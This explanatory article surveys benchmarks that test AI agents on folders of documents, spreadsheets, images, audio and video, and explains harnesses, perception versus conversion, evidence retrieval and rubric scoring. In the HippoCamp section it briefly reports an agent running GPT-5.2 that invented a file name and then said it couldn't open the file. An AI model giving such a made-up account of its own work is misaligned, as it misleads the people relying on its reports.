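# Testing AI agents on mixed files: documents, spreadsheets, images, audio and video

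## What is an agent asked to do when it is given a folder of mixed files?

An AI agent is a language model that calls software tools, reads what they return and repeats this until it submits an answer or a file. Since 2025 several companies and research groups have tested such agents on office and technical work. The tester gives the agent a written request and a folder, called the workspace, which might hold a scanned contract, a spreadsheet, two photographs and a meeting recording. The agent must return a finished piece of work, called the deliverable, such as a report, a workbook, a slide deck or an edited clip.

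### The model, the loop and the sandbox

A language model by itself takes in a prompt and puts out text, and it cannot open a file. It becomes an agent when it runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools, instructions, memory handling and limits.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, runs. The harness combines the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools into one prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop can run for hundreds of tool calls, and it ends when the model replies without requesting one. Tool calls can create and change files,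 so the main product is often already on the disk by then, and the final message may be only a notice that the file is ready.

Every tool result lengthens the prompt, and every model has a context window, a limit on the number of tokens it can handle in one call. (A token is a short chunk of text; images use tokens too.) When the prompt nears that limit, the harness replaces the record so far with a shorter version, a step that Bolin calls compaction. If the shorter version omits a figure from page 40 of a long report in the folder, the agent has to reopen the report to get it back.

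A model's commands can also delete files or send data where it should not go, so testers run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computer that usually starts fresh for each task. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of professional work on visually dense files, used a sandbox of this kind with Stirrup, a small open-source harness. Stirrup's four tools run shell commands and Python scripts, load an image into the model's view, search the web, and end the session. The agent has at most 250 turns and eight hours for a task, and no human steps in.

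The tools and limits an agent is given affect the result. A model that reads charts well can't use that skill if its harness can't pass it images. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* therefore treats any test of "an agent" as a test of the harness and the model together.

A task is a single test with defined inputs and criteria for success. In *MMTB* (2026), which focuses on audio and video files, each task has five parts: the instruction, the workspace, the tools the agent may use, the required location and format of the output, and an evaluator that scores the output. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks that different agents attempt under the same rules. A score summarizes the results as a number, such as the share of tasks solved or criteria met. An ablation is an experiment that removes one component, such as the image viewer, and measures what changes.

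### Formats, modalities and two ways of reading

A file's format (.pdf, .xlsx, .png) determines which programs can open it. Its modality is the kind of information inside: text, tables, images, sound or video. The difference matters in practice because an agent can tell little about a PDF's contents from its extension. One PDF can hold typed text that a script can copy exactly, a table whose meaning depends on which number is under which heading, a photograph, and a scanned page. The scan may look like text to a person, but unless someone has added a text layer, the file stores it only as pixels, and a script that extracts text will return nothing.

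Models can take in images, sound and video in two ways. With native perception, the model receives them directly. With conversion, another program first turns the file into a different form, which the model then reads. Text recognition (OCR) turns a picture of writing into characters, transcription turns speech into written words, and frame extraction pulls still images out of a video at intervals. Each of these loses information. Text recognition on a floor plan can return the room names and printed dimensions without the walls, a transcript drops the tone of voice, and frame extraction misses anything that happens between frames.

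Commercial services mix the two differently for each format. For a PDF, Anthropic's software turns every page into an image and supplies the extracted text alongside it, according to the company's *PDF support*. Amazon's cloud service also has a text-only mode, in which the model cannot see charts. A three-page PDF takes about 1,000 tokens as text and about 7,000 with the page images.

OpenAI's *File inputs* describes similar treatment for PDFs, but the service extracts only the text from Word and PowerPoint files, so the model doesn't receive a chart on a slide unless the user first saves the slides as a PDF. For spreadsheets, the service reads up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a model-written summary. According to OpenAI's *Optimizing file uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, the model gets both the text and the visual content of a PDF attached to a message, but only the text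 if the user stores the same PDF among a project's files.

With video, native perception and conversion are hard to separate. Google's *Video understanding* presents direct video input as a feature of its Gemini models, but the standard method still samples the video, by default at one frame per second. At that rate, a ninety-minute lecture comes to about five and a half thousand frames, according to *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens by up to 88%* in the trade publication PPC Land. In a newer mode, the model selects which stretches to load and whether to load them as frames, sound or transcript.

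These rules apply to files that a user attaches to a message. When an agent has a workspace, Stirrup instead gives it only the file paths, as text, so the agent has to choose how to read each file. It can run a script to extract the text of a report, or it can render the pages as images and look at them. Extracting the text is quick, and it is enough for a typed letter.

### One task from start to finish

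Google DeepMind keeps the 200 tasks in its benchmark private, but Singh and colleagues released ten other examples with their prompts, input files and marking criteria. In one, the agent receives six files and must review a fiscal year of staffing across 15 departments, as a workforce planning analyst would.

| File | What it supplies | How an agent can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Two flow charts (.png) | Staff leaving, voluntarily and involuntarily, by quarter | Load the image and look at it |
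| Headcount records (.csv) | The baseline number of staff | Read the text with a script |
| Rules (.pdf) | Staffing rules and tie-breaks | Extract the text or view the pages |
| Workbook template (.xlsx) | The company's branding | Open it with a script, then render it to see the styling |
| Logo (.jpg) | An image for the workbook | View it once and insert it |

The agent is asked to produce a branded workbook with two sheets that ranks, for each department, the other departments its staff most and least often come from.

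The agent first has to **find** its evidence. With six files this is easy, though it still has to open them to learn what they are for. The charts, headcount records and rules are relevant to the ranking, while the template and logo affect only how the workbook should look. The agent also has to search within files, since the tie-break rule is somewhere in the PDF. A larger folder may contain documents unrelated to the request, so the agent must pick out the required evidence, which is the files or parts of files without which the task cannot be solved.

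Then it has to **perceive** what the files contain. A short script can read the headcount records, and another can read the rules if they are typed. The two charts are harder to read because they are alluvial charts, similar to Sankey diagrams, in which bands run from one set of categories to another. Crunchr's *Visualizing Internal Mobility with Sankey Charts and Diagrams*, a software vendor's introduction to these diagrams, explains that the width of a band shows the volume of the flow. Text recognition might recover the department names and any printed numbers, but it would not recover where a band goes or how wide it is, and the ranking depends on both. So the agent has to look at the image, enlarge the crowded parts and follow the bands. With fifteen departments, each chart could show up to 210 flows from one department to another.

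To **combine** the evidence, the agent puts the two charts together and applies the written rules to the result. In an invented example, one chart shows four people moving from Sales to Finance and the other shows two more, while each chart shows three moving from Operations to Finance. Sales and Operations have each sent six people, so the agent needs the tie-break rule to rank them. If it misread the first chart's four as five, it would find no tie, never apply the rule, and put Sales ahead with seven. The workbook would still look orderly, and reading the rule correctly would not have helped, because the mistake came earlier.

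The agent must still produce the file, because a correct ranking in a chat message would not meet the request. It has to open the template, fill two sheets with entries for all 15 departments, place the logo and save a workbook that opens properly. Stirrup's sandbox includes Python libraries for office files, so most of this is programming. But a script can run without an error and still leave a column too narrow for its numbers or a logo on top of a heading.

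The agent therefore needs to **check** its work. It can render its workbook as images and inspect them, recalculate the totals, or go back to the charts and follow a few bands again. The agent decides whether to do any of this. The tool that ends a Stirrup session only confirms that the promised file exists.

Agents can move back and forth between these stages. An agent may return to a chart if a total looks wrong during the check, or change a calculation because of a rule on the last page of the PDF. When nothing prompts a second look, an early error stays in the work. Anthropic says agents are harder to test than models that answer a single prompt, partly because mistakes can spread and compound over many turns.

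Grading begins once the agent has stopped. The rubric for this one workbook lists 90 separate criteria. In the main benchmark, each criterion has a weight from 1 to 5, and an automatic grader, a model used in place of a human expert, marks the deliverable pass or fail on each one. An agent can therefore earn a good part of the marks and still hand in a workbook with wrong rankings. The published scores are partial marks of this kind. In November 2026, the best model in Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2, scored 57% on the climb criteria, the ones that a panel of earlier models did not reliably pass.

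### From single images to folders, 2020 to 2026

In 2020, a typical test of this kind consisted of one picture and one question. DocVQA (2020) asks questions about images of documents. MMMU (2023) covers many academic disciplines, but it also uses preselected images, allows no tools, and grades a multiple-choice or short answer. According to Singh and colleagues, tests of tool use in programming, on the web and in office software developed largely separately from this work. GAIA, also from 2023, tested general assistants with tools and graded a short final answer. The two kinds of test were combined when testers began to ask for finished files. OpenAI's GDPval (2025) collected deliverables from 44 occupations, and APEX-Agents followed in January 2026 with multi-file tasks from banking, consulting and law. In May 2026, *MMTB* made sound and video the main material. The Google DeepMind benchmark,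 which includes blueprints, radiographs and maps, came out that November, and its largest task has 45 input files.

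## How do these benchmarks differ from tests of perception?

A perception test measures whether a model can take in what an image, a page or a clip contains. The tester picks the material beforehand and sends it to the model with one question. The model answers in a single turn, without tools, either in a few words or by choosing from a list. An agent given a folder of files has to do most of the tester's work itself, including choosing which material to examine.

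### One page and one question

*DocVQA* (Mathew, Karatzas and Jawahar, 2020) is an early example for documents. It has 50,000 questions about 12,767 page images from an archive of industry documents. Remote workers wrote the questions while looking at a page and had to copy the answers from it word for word. For one scanned letter, the question is which ZIP code appears on it, and the answer is 80202. Answers average about two words, and people answered 94.36% of the questions correctly.

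The task is close to plain reading. The researchers chose the pages by hand and tried to avoid poor scans. In 87% of the test questions, the answer is an unbroken string in the output of commercial text recognition software, so a system with that output only has to pick the right words.

According to *Document Visual Question Answering Challenge 2020* (2020), the second task of a competition held that spring used questions about a whole collection of documents, and systems had to retrieve the evidence as well as answer. The organisers ranked the entries on retrieval alone.

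Later tests use harder material in much the same format. CharXiv (2024) uses charts from scientific papers. MMMU-Pro (2024) is MMMU, the test of academic subjects, changed to make guessing and other shortcuts harder. Singh and colleagues group CharXiv and MMMU-Pro with tests that supply preselected images in one turn without tools. Video-MME (2024) is a similar test for video, with multiple-choice questions about clips lasting from a few seconds to an hour.

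### GDP.pdf, a professional version

*GDP.pdf* (Garre, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) also allows a single turn and no tools, but its documents and questions come from people's work. Professionals in ten fields wrote 100 questions about PDFs such as leases, datasheets, insurance policies and floor plans. The model gets the original PDF with the question and replies in text. An automatic grader marks the reply against a rubric.

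In one human resources question, the model has to list the first five companies to offer paid bereavement leave, in order. The dates are in a table several pages long, and a footnote changes Mastercard's date, which takes it out of the top five. Most models ignored the footnote. In a construction question, the model has to find the most prominent window type in a schedule on one page and count those windows on a plan on another. Length was a poor guide to difficulty, because some of the hardest questions take up one line and concern only one table or chart.

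In July 2026 the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 30.7% of the items. By November GPT-6.1 Sol had reached 35% on the *GDP.pdf Leaderboard* maintained by Surge AI, the company behind the benchmark. Gemini 4 Neon led a separate run, Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark*, with 33.4%. The two lists aren't interchangeable because Garre and colleagues sent each provider the raw PDF and let the provider's own software prepare it, while Artificial Analysis does some PDF preparation and text recognition itself.

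These percentages make the models look worse than they are, for two reasons. First, a model passes an item only if it meets every criterion in the rubric. Artificial Analysis shows a reply by Gemini 3.5 Flash about a group of inherited tissue disorders that meets ten of eleven criteria but fails because it lists one related syndrome as a separate subtype. In an early set of results from Surge AI, GPT-5.5 met 76.76% of the criteria on average but passed only 25% of the items. Second, Garre and colleagues admitted a question only if at least two leading models had made a serious error on it, so a 35% pass rate doesn't mean that models fail 65% of ordinary document work.

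GDP.pdf also tests more than perception. In one insurance question, a motorhome that serves as someone's residence has caused a collision. The models read the main coverage clause correctly but granted the claim because they did not look for the exclusion that rules it out. Garre and colleagues could not sort most failures cleanly into errors of perception and errors of reasoning. Their format does, however, remove the need to choose files, use tools or make a finished product.

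### What an agent test adds

GDP.pdf includes the right document in the prompt. If the bereavement question were an agent task, the table would be in one of twenty personnel files, and the agent would have to find the right file and then make a slide showing the five companies in order.

The agent must then choose how to read the file, whereas the provider's software makes that choice for an attached PDF. An agent that used a script to extract only the table would miss the footnote and sort the wrong dates, even if its model had excellent visual perception.

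If the task also included a spreadsheet with each company's headcount, the agent would have to match the company names in the two files before combining their data, which a question about one page never requires.

These tasks take many steps. In Google DeepMind's MKA benchmark, which supplies 7.3 input files per task on average, GPT-6 Astra took 29 turns per task and Claude Fable 5.2 about 129, according to Singh and colleagues. At each turn the agent can run a faulty command or misread the result of a correct one. In 88% of MKA tasks the agent must also hand in a file, while the rest end in a written reply. An agent could correctly identify the five companies and still deliver a slide on which the fifth name runs off the edge.

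### Tests in between

Several benchmarks add only some of these demands. *GDP.xlsx* (2026) is close to GDP.pdf. The agent gets a single workbook or CSV file and can work on it over many steps, but the grader marks only its final message, not any files it makes. This is meant to test understanding a workbook separately from producing one.

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) is older and broader. It has 466 questions for general assistants, some with an attached image, spreadsheet, PDF or recording. The agent may search the web and run code, but it must give one short final answer, which a program compares with the key. In one example, the agent gets an Excel file of a fast-food chain's sales and must work out the total for food, excluding drinks. GPT-4 loaded the file with a script, added up five columns, leaving out soda, and gave the correct answer of $89,706.00.

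In 2023, people answered 92% of the GAIA questions correctly, while GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins answered 15%. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) recorded 64.8% on the 165 public questions for an agent running Claude Opus 4. A later benchmark, OmniGAIA, extends the idea to audio and video.

A single correct answer makes grading fast and hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how the agent reached it. GPT-4 without any tools solved some questions that annotators had needed the web to answer, mostly because it had memorised the facts. Browsing tests such as BrowseComp, and MM-BrowseComp for pages with images, also require a single answer, a short string or number found through a long search. An agent could do well on all of these tests without being able to lay out a report.

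Screen-control tests require more action from the agent. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets 369 tasks on a working Ubuntu desktop with ordinary programs, including a browser, an office suite and an image editor. The agent receives a screenshot, a text list of the buttons and fields on the screen, or both, and replies with mouse and keyboard commands, such as a click 300 pixels across and 540 down. A script then checks the state of the computer, for example whether the saved spreadsheet contains the right table. People completed 72.36% of the tasks, and the best model completed 12.24%.

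That low score combined errors in reasoning with errors in clicking. The best result came from GPT-4 working from the text listing, and no model that saw only screenshots scored above 5.8%. Xie and colleagues found inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of a sample of 550 failures, often after the model had written a correct plan. *Agent S* (2024) reports errors of this kind in 53% of the OSWorld tasks that one agent failed, and notes that a single task can contain several errors. An agent that plans to put a total in column B but clicks on column C fails the task, just as an agent that calculates the wrong total does.

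Misplaced clicks are now a much smaller problem for agents. By July 2026 leading agents had passed 85% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld, according to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026). XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 longer tasks, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of them. The researchers attribute the failures mainly to forgotten constraints, missed messages and skipped checks rather than to basic control of the screen. However, *OS-Omni* (November 2026) still lists clicks on neighbouring buttons and wrong cells among the errors of agents that work from screenshots alone, especially in dense office files. Singh and colleagues write that such errors dominate failures in screen-control tests, but this fits the results of 2024 better than those of 2026.

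| Test | What the model gets | Tools | What the grader marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA, CharXiv, MMMU-Pro | Chosen images and a question | None | A short answer or a choice |
| Video-MME | A chosen clip and a question | None | A choice |
| GDP.pdf | A question with the PDF attached | None | A text reply, by rubric |
| GDP.xlsx | One workbook or CSV file | Code | A text reply, by rubric |
| GAIA | A question, sometimes with a file | Web and code | One short answer |
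| BrowseComp, MM-BrowseComp | A question | Web search | One short answer |
| OSWorld | A live desktop | Mouse and keyboard | The final state of the computer |
| MKA | A folder of 2 to 45 files | Code, image viewer, web search | Usually a finished file, by rubric |

### Why a high perception score can go with a low task score

Take the five stages of the staffing task: finding the evidence, perceiving it, combining it, producing the file and checking it. Assume that an agent gets each stage right in 90% of tasks, that one failed stage spoils the result, and that the failures are independent of each other. The share of tasks in which all five go right is then

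0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

So an agent that reads nine charts in ten correctly would complete about six tasks in ten. Perfect perception would raise that only to about 66% (0.9⁴) if the other four stages stayed at 90%. To complete 90% of the tasks, the agent would need to succeed about 98% of the time at every stage.

The calculation is only a guide, because its assumptions are wrong in ways that affect the result. Different kinds of failure often occur on the same tasks. With the same five failure rates, the agent could complete anywhere from 50% of tasks, if no two failures ever fell on the same task, to 90%, if all five kinds fell on the same difficult tasks.

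Results from OSWorld 2.0 suggest that success at one checkpoint can be strongly linked to success at others. Its tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, and the best agent earned 54.8% of the available marks. If the agent had passed each checkpoint independently with a probability of 54.8%, it would have completed fewer than one task in ten million. It completed about one in five. This is surely partly because some tasks are much easier than others, but one mistake can also fail several checkpoints within a task. In the MKA rubrics, 29.5% of the criteria list other criteria as prerequisites, so an agent that misreads a drawing can also fail the criteria for the calculation and conclusion that depend on it.

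Checking can let an agent recover from earlier mistakes, which a calculation that treats it as just another stage to pass leaves out. If each of four stages succeeds 90% of the time, about 34% of tasks are spoiled. If the agent then found and repaired half of those, it would complete about 83% of all tasks. In OSWorld 2.0, however, recovery and repair together took up less than 7% of any agent's effort. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) tested recovery on 1,216 cases drawn from screen-control runs that contained mistakes. The average success rate was 43.1% when the mistake involved the wrong button or menu item, and 35.2% when an agent had picked the right target but missed it.

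A 90% score on DocVQA also can't simply be used in this calculation as the agent's chance of reading its own files correctly. Multiplying the rates gives an exact result, even if the stages aren't independent, when each rate comes only from runs in which every earlier stage succeeded. A perception benchmark doesn't provide such a rate, because a tester chose its images, whereas an agent may render the wrong page, render the right one too small to read, or never look at it.

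### Finding the cause of a failure

One weakness of end-to-end scores is that they don't show why an agent made a mistake. Suppose an agent's staffing workbook puts Sales above Operations when the two should tie. The agent may have misread a band in the chart, overlooked the tie-break rule or sorted the wrong column. It loses the same marks in each case, though the fixes are very different.

Mialon and colleagues accept this drawback for GAIA, which scores the system as a whole and doesn't trace an error to the browser or the vision component. They argue that future models could absorb such components, and that a test should outlast the current architecture. This is a fair defence of GAIA as a measure of progress, but it is less help to someone who has to decide what to fix.

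A perception test can help locate the cause of an error. The tester gives the model the same chart by itself and asks how wide one band is. If the answer is wrong, the error can't have come from the search for files or the code that built the workbook. GDP.pdf also gives some evidence of where errors arise. In one engineering question, the models that failed had found the right plot in a datasheet but gave values far outside the range of its curves. In an insurance example from Surge AI, models placed a house inside a storm's hail zone although the map showed it outside, and missed visible hail damage in the photographs. They then stated the results confidently in a neat table. A reviewer who saw only the table might well have suspected the models' reasoning rather than their perception.

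Researchers who study screen control have taken the same approach. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) sorts failures into misunderstood goals, misread screens, overlooked hidden operations and missed clicks. It counts an error as a missed click only if the model's written reasoning names the correct target. Desktop-Delta Bench uses workflows like those in OSWorld but scores single screen changes instead of whole tasks. Other experiments remove an agent's image viewer to measure how much of a complete task depends on seeing.

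A correct answer about the chart in isolation proves less than a wrong one, because it shows only that the model can read that chart at that size when it has a single question to answer. In the failed run, the agent may have looked at a whole page shrunk to fit, with the bands for fifteen departments a few pixels apart.

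## Can agents find the right evidence in a large folder?

The staffing task had only six files, so an agent could open every one. A worker's computer can hold thousands, and a request for a report seldom lists the files it depends on. Four benchmarks from March to June 2026 tested agents on collections of this size. Agents lost marks because they missed files or pages, but they also got many questions wrong when testers gave them the right pages. All the scores come from models older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

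### What a text search can't reach

An agent usually starts by listing the folder and searching it for words. The search tools compare characters, so a search for "invoice" finds that word in a plain-text email or a CSV file. It misses a photograph of an invoice, a scanned invoice without a text layer, and a recording of people discussing one. File names help only if someone chose descriptive ones, and phones tend to name pictures by number or date.

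An agent has three options for finding evidence in a large folder. It can open the files one by one. It can build an index by running text recognition, transcription or image captioning over the whole folder, then search the output. Or it can sample the contents, for example by looking at a few frames from each video.

Opening every file in a large folder soon takes too many tokens. One of the four benchmarks uses an archive of 89,000 pages. Anthropic's PDF service uses about 7,000 tokens for three pages, so looking at every page once would take about 208 million tokens. With an index, the agent does most of the processing once, but a search for a client's name won't find an image captioned "two people at a table". Sampling uses fewer tokens, but it can skip the minute of video that contains the evidence.

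*OfficeQA Pro*, a study for the software company Databricks (Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi et al., 2026), tested agents on an archive of US Treasury Bulletins, published since 1939. The issues from before 1996 are scans, and the researchers removed any text layer from the PDFs. An agent running GPT-5.4 worked through them page by page with text recognition software. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 82 tool calls and 31 minutes per question. When the researchers gave it only the pages it needed, it made 27 calls and took 7 minutes, and the cost per question fell from $4.55 to $1.19.

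### A computer full of pictures and recordings

For *HippoCamp*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) built three imitation personal computers with more than 2,000 files between them. They pooled files from people they had interviewed, replaced the identifying details, and gave each computer a fictional owner. Bei is a student who makes videos, Adam works in law, and Victoria is a financial analyst. About two thirds of Bei's files are images (38.5%), videos (18.1%) or audio (9.8%). On the other two computers, at least about 80% of the files are documents.

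The benchmark has 581 questions of two kinds. Factual questions ask for something specific, such as which class some notes on the maximum flow problem come from. Profiling questions ask about habits, preferences or plans, and the agent has to infer the answer from many small clues. GPT-4o marked each answer right or wrong.

The best system was ChatGPT's agent mode, which answered 62.8% of the factual questions and 48.3% of the profiling questions correctly. Its factual score was 90.3% on Adam's computer, 67.0% on Victoria's and 31.2% on Bei's.

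Yang and colleagues attribute that drop more to Bei's informal filing and the number of different people who appear in the files than to the pictures and videos. Bei's computer differs from the others in all three ways, so the scores can't show how much each one contributed.

One profiling question asks what the owner usually does each week for their health. The evidence is in calendar entries, running logs, photographs, voice memos, notes and emails. The systems failed on it in quite different ways:

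- A standard retrieval system, which selects the passages closest in meaning to the question and passes them to a model, selected a 2017 annual report from Walmart. The word "health" in the company's disclosures may have misled it.
- Search-R1, a model trained to search in several steps, gave general health advice even though relevant files were available.
- An agent running GPT-5.2 invented a file called Health_Journal_2024_Q4.txt and then reported that it couldn't open it.
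- ChatGPT's agent mode found real health records but attributed the routine to the owner's pet.

Only the Walmart case is plainly a failure to find the right files. The pet case is a failure to understand them.

### Versions and hidden dependencies

An agent can choose the wrong file even when that file is on the right subject. For example, a folder might contain budget_v3.xlsx, budget_final.xlsx and a board report whose total someone copied from version 3. An agent asked to update the report has to work out that the total came from the older workbook, even if neither file mentions the other. A search for "budget" will probably return both workbooks, and the word "final" in a file name doesn't prove that nobody revised the budget later.

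The same problem affects single numbers in the Treasury Bulletins. The September 2013 issue gives US liabilities to foreigners for March, May and June 2013, and the December issue gives revised values for the same months. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found that agents often took the first plausible figure, even when they were instructed to use the latest one. Attempts to make the agents check for revisions often led to repeated searches, which filled the context window until the agents lost track of figures they had already confirmed.

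*Workspace-Bench 1.0* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around such relations. It has 388 tasks and five simulated workspaces, for an operations manager, a logistics manager, a product manager, a software developer and a researcher. The workspaces hold 20,476 files of 74 types, in folders up to eight levels deep. The researchers used models to generate the folder trees, filled them with public documents, and had models write related emails and meeting notes. They also added redundant folders and ambiguous names.

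A task needs 4.7 files on average, and 136 of the tasks require the agent to trace versions or work out which file came from which. For every task, annotators drew a graph of the necessary files and the links between them, so the researchers could score agents separately on finding files and on recognising how they are related.

Both scores use a measure called F1. For files, precision (P) is the share of the files the agent used that belong in the graph, and recall (R) is the share of the files in the graph that the agent used. The score combines them:

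F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An agent that uses all five necessary files and five irrelevant ones has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is about 0.67. The score for links works the same way.

Agents scored clearly higher on files than on links, and Tang and colleagues conclude that agents find relations harder to understand. But part of the gap comes from the method. A link counts only if the agent has identified both files, so an agent with an independent 80% chance of identifying each file can get at most 64% of the links. A model also reconstructed each agent's graph from its activity log and was told to leave out anything doubtful, so an agent could use a relation correctly and get no credit because it didn't appear in the log.

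The task results still suggest a weakness. The best combination of model and harness was GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, running in DeepAgent. It met at least 70% of the criteria on nearly half of the folder-exploration tasks, but on only about 30% of the tasks that require connecting different kinds of file. Version tracing was also among the weakest abilities for most agents.

The published scores come from a representative subset of 100 tasks. GLM-5.1 in DeepAgent met 61.0% of all criteria, the highest score among 28 combinations of model and harness, and it met every criterion in 16% of the tasks. The average score across all combinations was 43.3%, with 51.4% on easy tasks and 35.7% on hard ones.

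Twenty experts met 80.7% of the criteria and did about as well on the hard tasks as on the easy ones. They could use agents as assistants, so their score reflects what people can do with agents rather than alone.

Results on individual tasks vary a lot. In one task, a product manager needs a slide deck about a strategy meeting, based on seven files. GLM-5.1 met 21 of the 25 criteria with the OpenClaw harness and none with the DeepAgent harness, although the model did better overall with DeepAgent.

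Missing content and faulty reasoning accounted for most of the failed criteria. When content was missing, the agent may never have opened the file, or may have read it and left the point out.

### Is it harder to find a file or to read it?

*OfficeQA Pro* gives the most direct answer, because it tested agents on the same 133 questions with different amounts of help. One question asks for the slope and intercept of a line fitted to income tax receipts from 1929 to 1942. Almost all the answers are numbers, and the scores below count only exact matches. The researchers had removed questions that two earlier models could answer from memory and questions that two strong agents both answered correctly, so the remaining set is harder than ordinary archive work.

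| What the system gets (March 2026) | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | under 1% | under 3% | under 3% |
| Web search | 11.3% | under 12% | under 12% |
| Agent, whole archive as PDFs | 36.1% | 48.1% | 18.1% |
| Agent, whole archive as text | 56.4% | 54.1% | 29.3% |
| Agent, right pages as PDFs | 54.9% | 60.9% | 39.1% |
| Agent, right pages as text | 65.4% | 66.9% | 46.6% |

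The models could rarely give exact answers from memory, though they often knew the rough size of a number. When answers within 5% counted as correct, the scores from memory rose to between 17% and 24%. An output limit partly explains the results with web search, since Claude Opus 4.6 ran out of tokens before answering in about 80% of cases.

The last four rows separate the difficulty of finding the right pages from the difficulty of reading them. With PDFs, the three agents averaged 34.1% when they had the whole archive and 51.6% when they were given the right pages. With text versions, the average rose from 46.6% to 59.7%. Trouble finding the evidence therefore accounts for roughly 13 to 18 of the percentage points the agents lost. They still lost 40 to 48 points when they had the right pages.

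That remainder includes both calculation and reading errors. Even with clean text, agents rounded too early, used the wrong formula or took a value from the wrong row or column.

The smaller gain with text suggests that some of what looks like poor searching in the PDF rows is really poor reading, because an agent can't search a scan for a phrase until it has converted the scan to text correctly. The researchers also supplied pages rather than whole issues of 100 to 200 pages, so the gain covers both choosing the right document and searching within it.

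Most questions seem to require only a few documents. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists the issues that contain the answers to 100 of the questions, half of which come from an easier set. Of the first 31 questions, 25 require only one issue.

Once the right pages were available, running a model as an agent didn't always help. In a single call with the same PDF pages and web search, GPT-5.4 scored 57.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 52.6%, both higher than they scored as agents. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 36.1% this way, compared with 60.9% as an agent.

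People also had trouble with the archive. Three annotators who had helped write questions for the benchmark tried 30 questions, including some from the easier set but none they had written or reviewed. They averaged 34.6% with the whole archive and 51.1% with the right pages. The three agents averaged 50.0% and 71.1% on the same questions and PDFs. When the annotators had the right pages, their most common mistake was choosing a similar figure, such as one for "Public Debt Securities" when the question asked for total interest-bearing public debt.

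Yang and colleagues conclude that most failures on their three computers happened after the agents had found relevant files. On factual questions, an agent running the small model Qwen3-30B-A3B had the highest F1 for finding files, 43.1%, but answered only 28.5% of the questions correctly. ChatGPT's agent mode had a lower F1, 35.3%, but answered 62.8% correctly. Few of the audited failures in DataSpace, another benchmark, came from choosing the wrong source.

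*HippoCamp* provides weaker evidence than the Treasury archive because the researchers didn't hand the agents the right files. They report separate scores for search, perception and reasoning, but each score covers the questions that need that ability, so the scores don't show which stage failed.

The profiling and factual headings in that breakdown also appear to be swapped. It gives Search-R1 22.1% on profiling questions and 5.0% on factual ones, while the main results give it 5.0% and 25.3%. If so, the paper's finding that ChatGPT's agent mode was weak at perception on profiling questions (28.5%, against 56.5% for search) applies to the factual questions instead. The agent mode's weakest area on profiling questions would be reasoning, at 33.8%.

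An experiment in *AGORA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that searching can still be a major difficulty for an agent. The benchmark has 362 questions about 9,664 workplace documents, which the researchers sorted into eight collections by field and converted to text. Each question has one numerical answer, and the agent normally searches only the collection for the question's field. For 104 questions, the researchers enlarged the search space but kept the question and evidence the same.

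GPT-5.5 answered 54.8% of the questions correctly with one collection and 56.7% with all eight in separate folders, so the extra files did no measurable harm when they were sorted. Its score fell to 38.5% when all the documents were in a single folder with no field labels. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 46.2% with one collection, 40.4% with separate folders and 37.5% with a single folder. One question is worth about one point, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

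The harness mattered about as much as the folders. GPT-5.5's score rose from 54.8% to 68.3% on the same questions when the researchers replaced their minimal harness, which offers only a command line, with a fuller one called OpenHands.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best model on the full benchmark, with 59.4%. On a sample of 40 questions, graduate researchers using a text editor's search function answered 33 correctly, and Gemini answered 24. People did worse than agents on the Treasury archive, but the two results don't necessarily conflict, because the human samples are small and the archive has many near-identical statistics and requires exact calculations.

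*AGORA* tests search in text only. The researchers excluded 31,300 PDF pages, about 4% of the total, because text recognition had failed on them. An agent working in a real archive would have to deal with such pages.

Guo and colleagues also sorted the errors by type. For nearly all the models, the main types were skipping a necessary document, taking the wrong value from the right document and ignoring an instruction. GPT-5.5 was an exception. Its most common failure was running out of context, turns, time or computing resources, which happened on 24.6% of the questions.

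Longer searches mostly ended in wrong answers. Guo and colleagues think this shows the agents had lost direction, but harder questions also need longer searches, so a higher turn limit might still help on some of them.

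## Can an agent do the work by turning documents and spreadsheets into text?

Converting files to text often helps an agent. On the Treasury Bulletins, for example, all three agents did better with text versions of the right pages than with the PDFs. Most of the questions there are about printed numbers, which a careful conversion keeps. Conversion does more harm when the task depends on something other than words and numbers, because the text version can look complete to the agent even when something is missing.

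Singh and colleagues report that agents also tend to convert documents into plain text or CSV files and to run text recognition on images, even when the underlying model would do better processing the images directly. They attribute this habit to training that centres on programming.

### What text leaves out of a picture

| File | What a text version usually keeps | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
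| Scanned form | Printed words | Ticked boxes, crossings-out, some handwriting |
| Chart | Title, axis labels, printed values | Bar heights, the path of a line, which colour stands for which series |
| Engineering drawing | Dimensions and notes | Which edge a dimension refers to, the gaps between features |
| Photograph | Any lettering in the picture | Nearly everything else |

A captioning model usually describes a photograph before anyone has asked a question about it. The caption "a two-lane road after rain" may be accurate, but it doesn't help someone count the potholes.

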